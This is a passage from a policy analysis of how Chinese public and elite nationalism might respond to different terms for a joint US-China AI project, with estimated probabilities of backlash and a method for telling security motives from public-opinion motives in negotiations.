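One-sided inspection is the most dangerous of the five. People living near a data centre would see the inspectors arrive, and American officials would announce what they had found. Such inspections would contradict what Beijing has said about reciprocity, sovereignty and unilateral constraints, and giving inspectors legal immunity would invite comparison with extraterritoriality. The security services, the armed forces and the laboratories would object first. Chinese officials are wary of foreign organisations even in less sensitive fields. The newsletter ChinaTalk explains that a law adopted in 2016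 requires foreign charities in China to register an office or work through an approved partner, in a system that the public security authorities oversee.

If China accepted a junior, monitored or inspected role, elite criticism would be very likely and heavy online criticism nearly certain. There is a real chance that Beijing would then reverse the policy. This forecast depends more than the others on the assumption that Xi has signed, because he would probably refuse such terms.

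Reciprocal inspection would be as public as one-sided inspection, but Chinese media could show Chinese inspectors entering a laboratory in California. It would contradict little that Beijing has said, and the *Global Times* has accepted the principle. Chinese security officials would still object, since an American inspector could steal a design even if Chinese inspectors were visiting American laboratories. The most likely visible reaction is online criticism. The arrangement would become much harder to defend to nationalists if an American company or Congress refused to admit a Chinese team, because inspection would then be one-sided.

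The table gives rough numbers for these judgments. The numbers are estimates, not calculations, and someone who weighed the same evidence differently could reasonably double or halve them.

| | Likeliest grade | Chance of marches in several cities | Chance that opposition reverses the policy or weakens a leader | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minority vote** | Online criticism | 2% | 5% | Moderate |
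| **Delayed access** | Online criticism | 1% | 3% | Moderate |
| **Monitoring in China alone** | Elite criticism | 1% | 10% | Low |
| **Inspection in China alone** | Elite criticism, with heavy online criticism | 5% | 20% | Low |
| **Inspection in both countries** | Online criticism | 1% | 5% | Moderate |

Marches are unlikely because the police have prevented or quickly contained anti-foreign protests since 2012, and they are getting better tools. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* describes AI systems that Chinese security bodies use to watch people they consider sensitive and flag possible unrest early. These systems also raise false alarms, and local officials have reason to manipulate the data, so leaders might overestimate or underestimate opposition to an agreement.

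In every row, the chance of a reversal is higher than the chance of marches, because elites can act without crowds.

### The case that a backlash would be decisive

The argument that nationalism would make the project fail is that a Chinese leader would risk a great deal by giving the United States authority over AI, and would know this beforehand. It does not depend on predicting large protests.

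AI matters more to Chinese elites than audit papers or tariffs do. Liu Shaoshan, another researcher quoted against Amodei, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. Both governments now describe it this way. Critics could therefore accuse a leader who accepted a junior role of letting Washington decide how powerful China may become. They could take most of their argument from official media, which already refer to hegemony, containment and unilateral constraints, and officials could repeat it safely because it is the Party's own language.

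Inspections would also keep giving critics new material, because they continue long after a treaty is signed. Suppose inspectors make ten visits a year, and each visit has a 1 percent chance of producing an incident that embarrasses Beijing, such as a quarrel at a gate or an accusation of spying. Over five years and fifty visits, the chance of at least one such incident is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). An American president could add to the embarrassment by boasting about what the inspectors had found.

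Some of the people watching could hurt Xi. In 1999, ministries with something to lose used nationalist anger against Zhu Rongji, even though his offer gave foreigners no say in military technology. An AI agreement would give generals, security chiefs and company founders a common grievance shortly before or after the 2027 Party congress. A cautious leader might refuse for that reason alone, and outsiders would see the refusals without knowing why.

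The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that officials with grievances would act on them. Zhu kept his post and China joined the WTO anyway. Xi has much firmer control of the Party than Jiang Zemin had in 1999, and the officials with the strongest objections have watched him remove most of the military leadership. Anyone making the argument also has to explain why those officials would wait until Xi had signed before objecting. If they first persuaded him to refuse because inspectors might steal secrets, they would stop the project without any help from public opinion.

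### The case that it would be manageable

The argument against expecting a backlash is that the public would not need to know or care much about the agreement. Most of it would concern computing limits, access dates and committee votes, which people rarely protest over. The authorities could delete posts that called for protest and leave up some complaints. In the surveys described earlier, most Chinese respondents wanted neither submission nor permanent hostility to the United States, and a clear majority saw technological innovation as a common interest.

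Xi could also offer plenty of respectable reasons for joining. He has said for months that AI must remain under human control. Chinese regulators have warned of machines that seek power, and the *People's Daily* has printed a Chinese scientist's call for an international body with the power to act. Officials defending a joint project could quote all of them without mentioning an American. They could also cite the July break-in at Hugging Face and say that China was joining to keep watch on reckless American companies.

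State media could change their message quickly. Talk of a "low-carbon conspiracy" disappeared from Chinese debate once climate policy changed, and coverage of Trump became much friendlier when Xi wanted it to. The official line on AI does not rule out cooperation. Chinese officials object to terms that bind only China, so if the government won some form of reciprocity, it could claim to have got what it asked for.

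This argument is persuasive for delayed access and reciprocal inspection, and fairly persuasive for a minority vote. It is least persuasive for inspection in China alone, because officials could find very little in their own past statements to justify it. The argument also assumes that Xi wants the agreement. If he were unsure, he might take the first wave of angry posts as a reason to delay, and delay might end the project if its American partners were already doubtful.

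Most of the evidence therefore suggests that Beijing could contain a public backlash against anything short of one-sided inspection. How far other leaders could resist Xi is less certain, because outsiders see little of what happens among them.

### Exclusion can humiliate too

A junior role might hurt national pride, but so might having no role. If the United States built far more capable AI with Britain, Japan and South Korea but not China, Chinese nationalists might remember the part of the humiliation narrative in which China was robbed because it had fallen behind. The NeurIPS dispute showed how quickly Chinese scientists react to being shut out. The *Global Times* complained that Amodei wanted to exclude China, but did not say that China should have nothing to do with American rules.

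However, the public can blame foreigners for shutting China out, but it can blame Beijing for accepting a junior role. Chinese leaders may prefer an insult from Washington to an accusation of weakness at home, even if exclusion and a junior role make people equally angry.

Chinese leaders can also turn exclusion into a source of pride. Since 2011, American law has largely prevented NASA from working with the Chinese government, and China never joined the International Space Station. It built its own station, finishing the basic structure in 2022, and Chinese media present it as proof that the country can succeed without American permission. If Beijing turned down a junior role in an AI project, it would probably promise a Chinese alternative.

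That promise would be convincing only while Chinese AI kept up. If Beijing refused to join and two years later the joint project produced medicines or weapons that no Chinese laboratory could match, critics could say that the leadership had chosen pride over strength. The refusal might then become more embarrassing than a minority vote would have been. But leaders would face anger over a concession at once, and anger over falling behind only later, perhaps after those responsible had retired. The prospect of exclusion is therefore likely to push Beijing towards joining only if the gap is already visible when it decides. At present most Chinese officials and companies seem to think they can close it.

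### Refusing for security, citing the public

Beijing might refuse inspectors because it fears espionage, but tell Washington that the Chinese people would never accept them. Blaming public opinion is more convenient because it reveals nothing about what Chinese laboratories are hiding and lets the negotiator sound regretful.

China's security officials have strong reasons of their own to refuse monitoring or inspection. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, NDTV reports. He also reportedly warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party*, 2026). A minister with these fears probably would not want Americans to read the logs of Chinese data centres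 or learn how the police use AI.

Fear of the public and fear of espionage would lead to the same refusal, but they should produce different behaviour before it:

| What happens in the talks | If leaders fear the public | If leaders fear espionage |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington offers to keep the terms secret** | Beijing becomes more willing | No change |
| **Neutral countries supply the inspectors** | More willing, because no Americans appear on Chinese soil | Little change, because secrets could still reach Washington |
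| **Inspectors may count chips but not read logs** | Little change | More willing |
| **Chinese negotiators ask for changes** | They want new titles, equal ceremonies and visits to American sites | They want to exclude certain rooms, records and staff |
| **Angry posts spread before a decision** | Censors delete them | Censors leave them up, or state media repeat them |

The last row is the easiest for outsiders to observe but also the easiest to misread, because a government that feared the public might leave some angry posts online to strengthen its negotiators' position. Researchers could learn more by checking when the anger began. If state media started it after Beijing had rejected the terms, as mostly happened in May 2019, public opinion probably did not cause the rejection.

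A third possibility is that the objection is a bargaining tactic. A negotiator who cited public opinion only for leverage should drop the objection once Washington offered something valuable, such as more chips, even if the inspections stayed just as visible and intrusive. One who really feared protests or spying might also accept a good enough offer, but he should first ask for changes to the inspections themselves.

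These motives will often be mixed, because a security official can also be a nationalist and may find foreign inspectors both dangerous and insulting. Mao objected to the Soviet fleet on both grounds and probably did not separate them. When the motives overlap, the response to a secret offer is the most useful test. American negotiators are the only outsiders likely to see that response, and they may not be free to describe it for decades.
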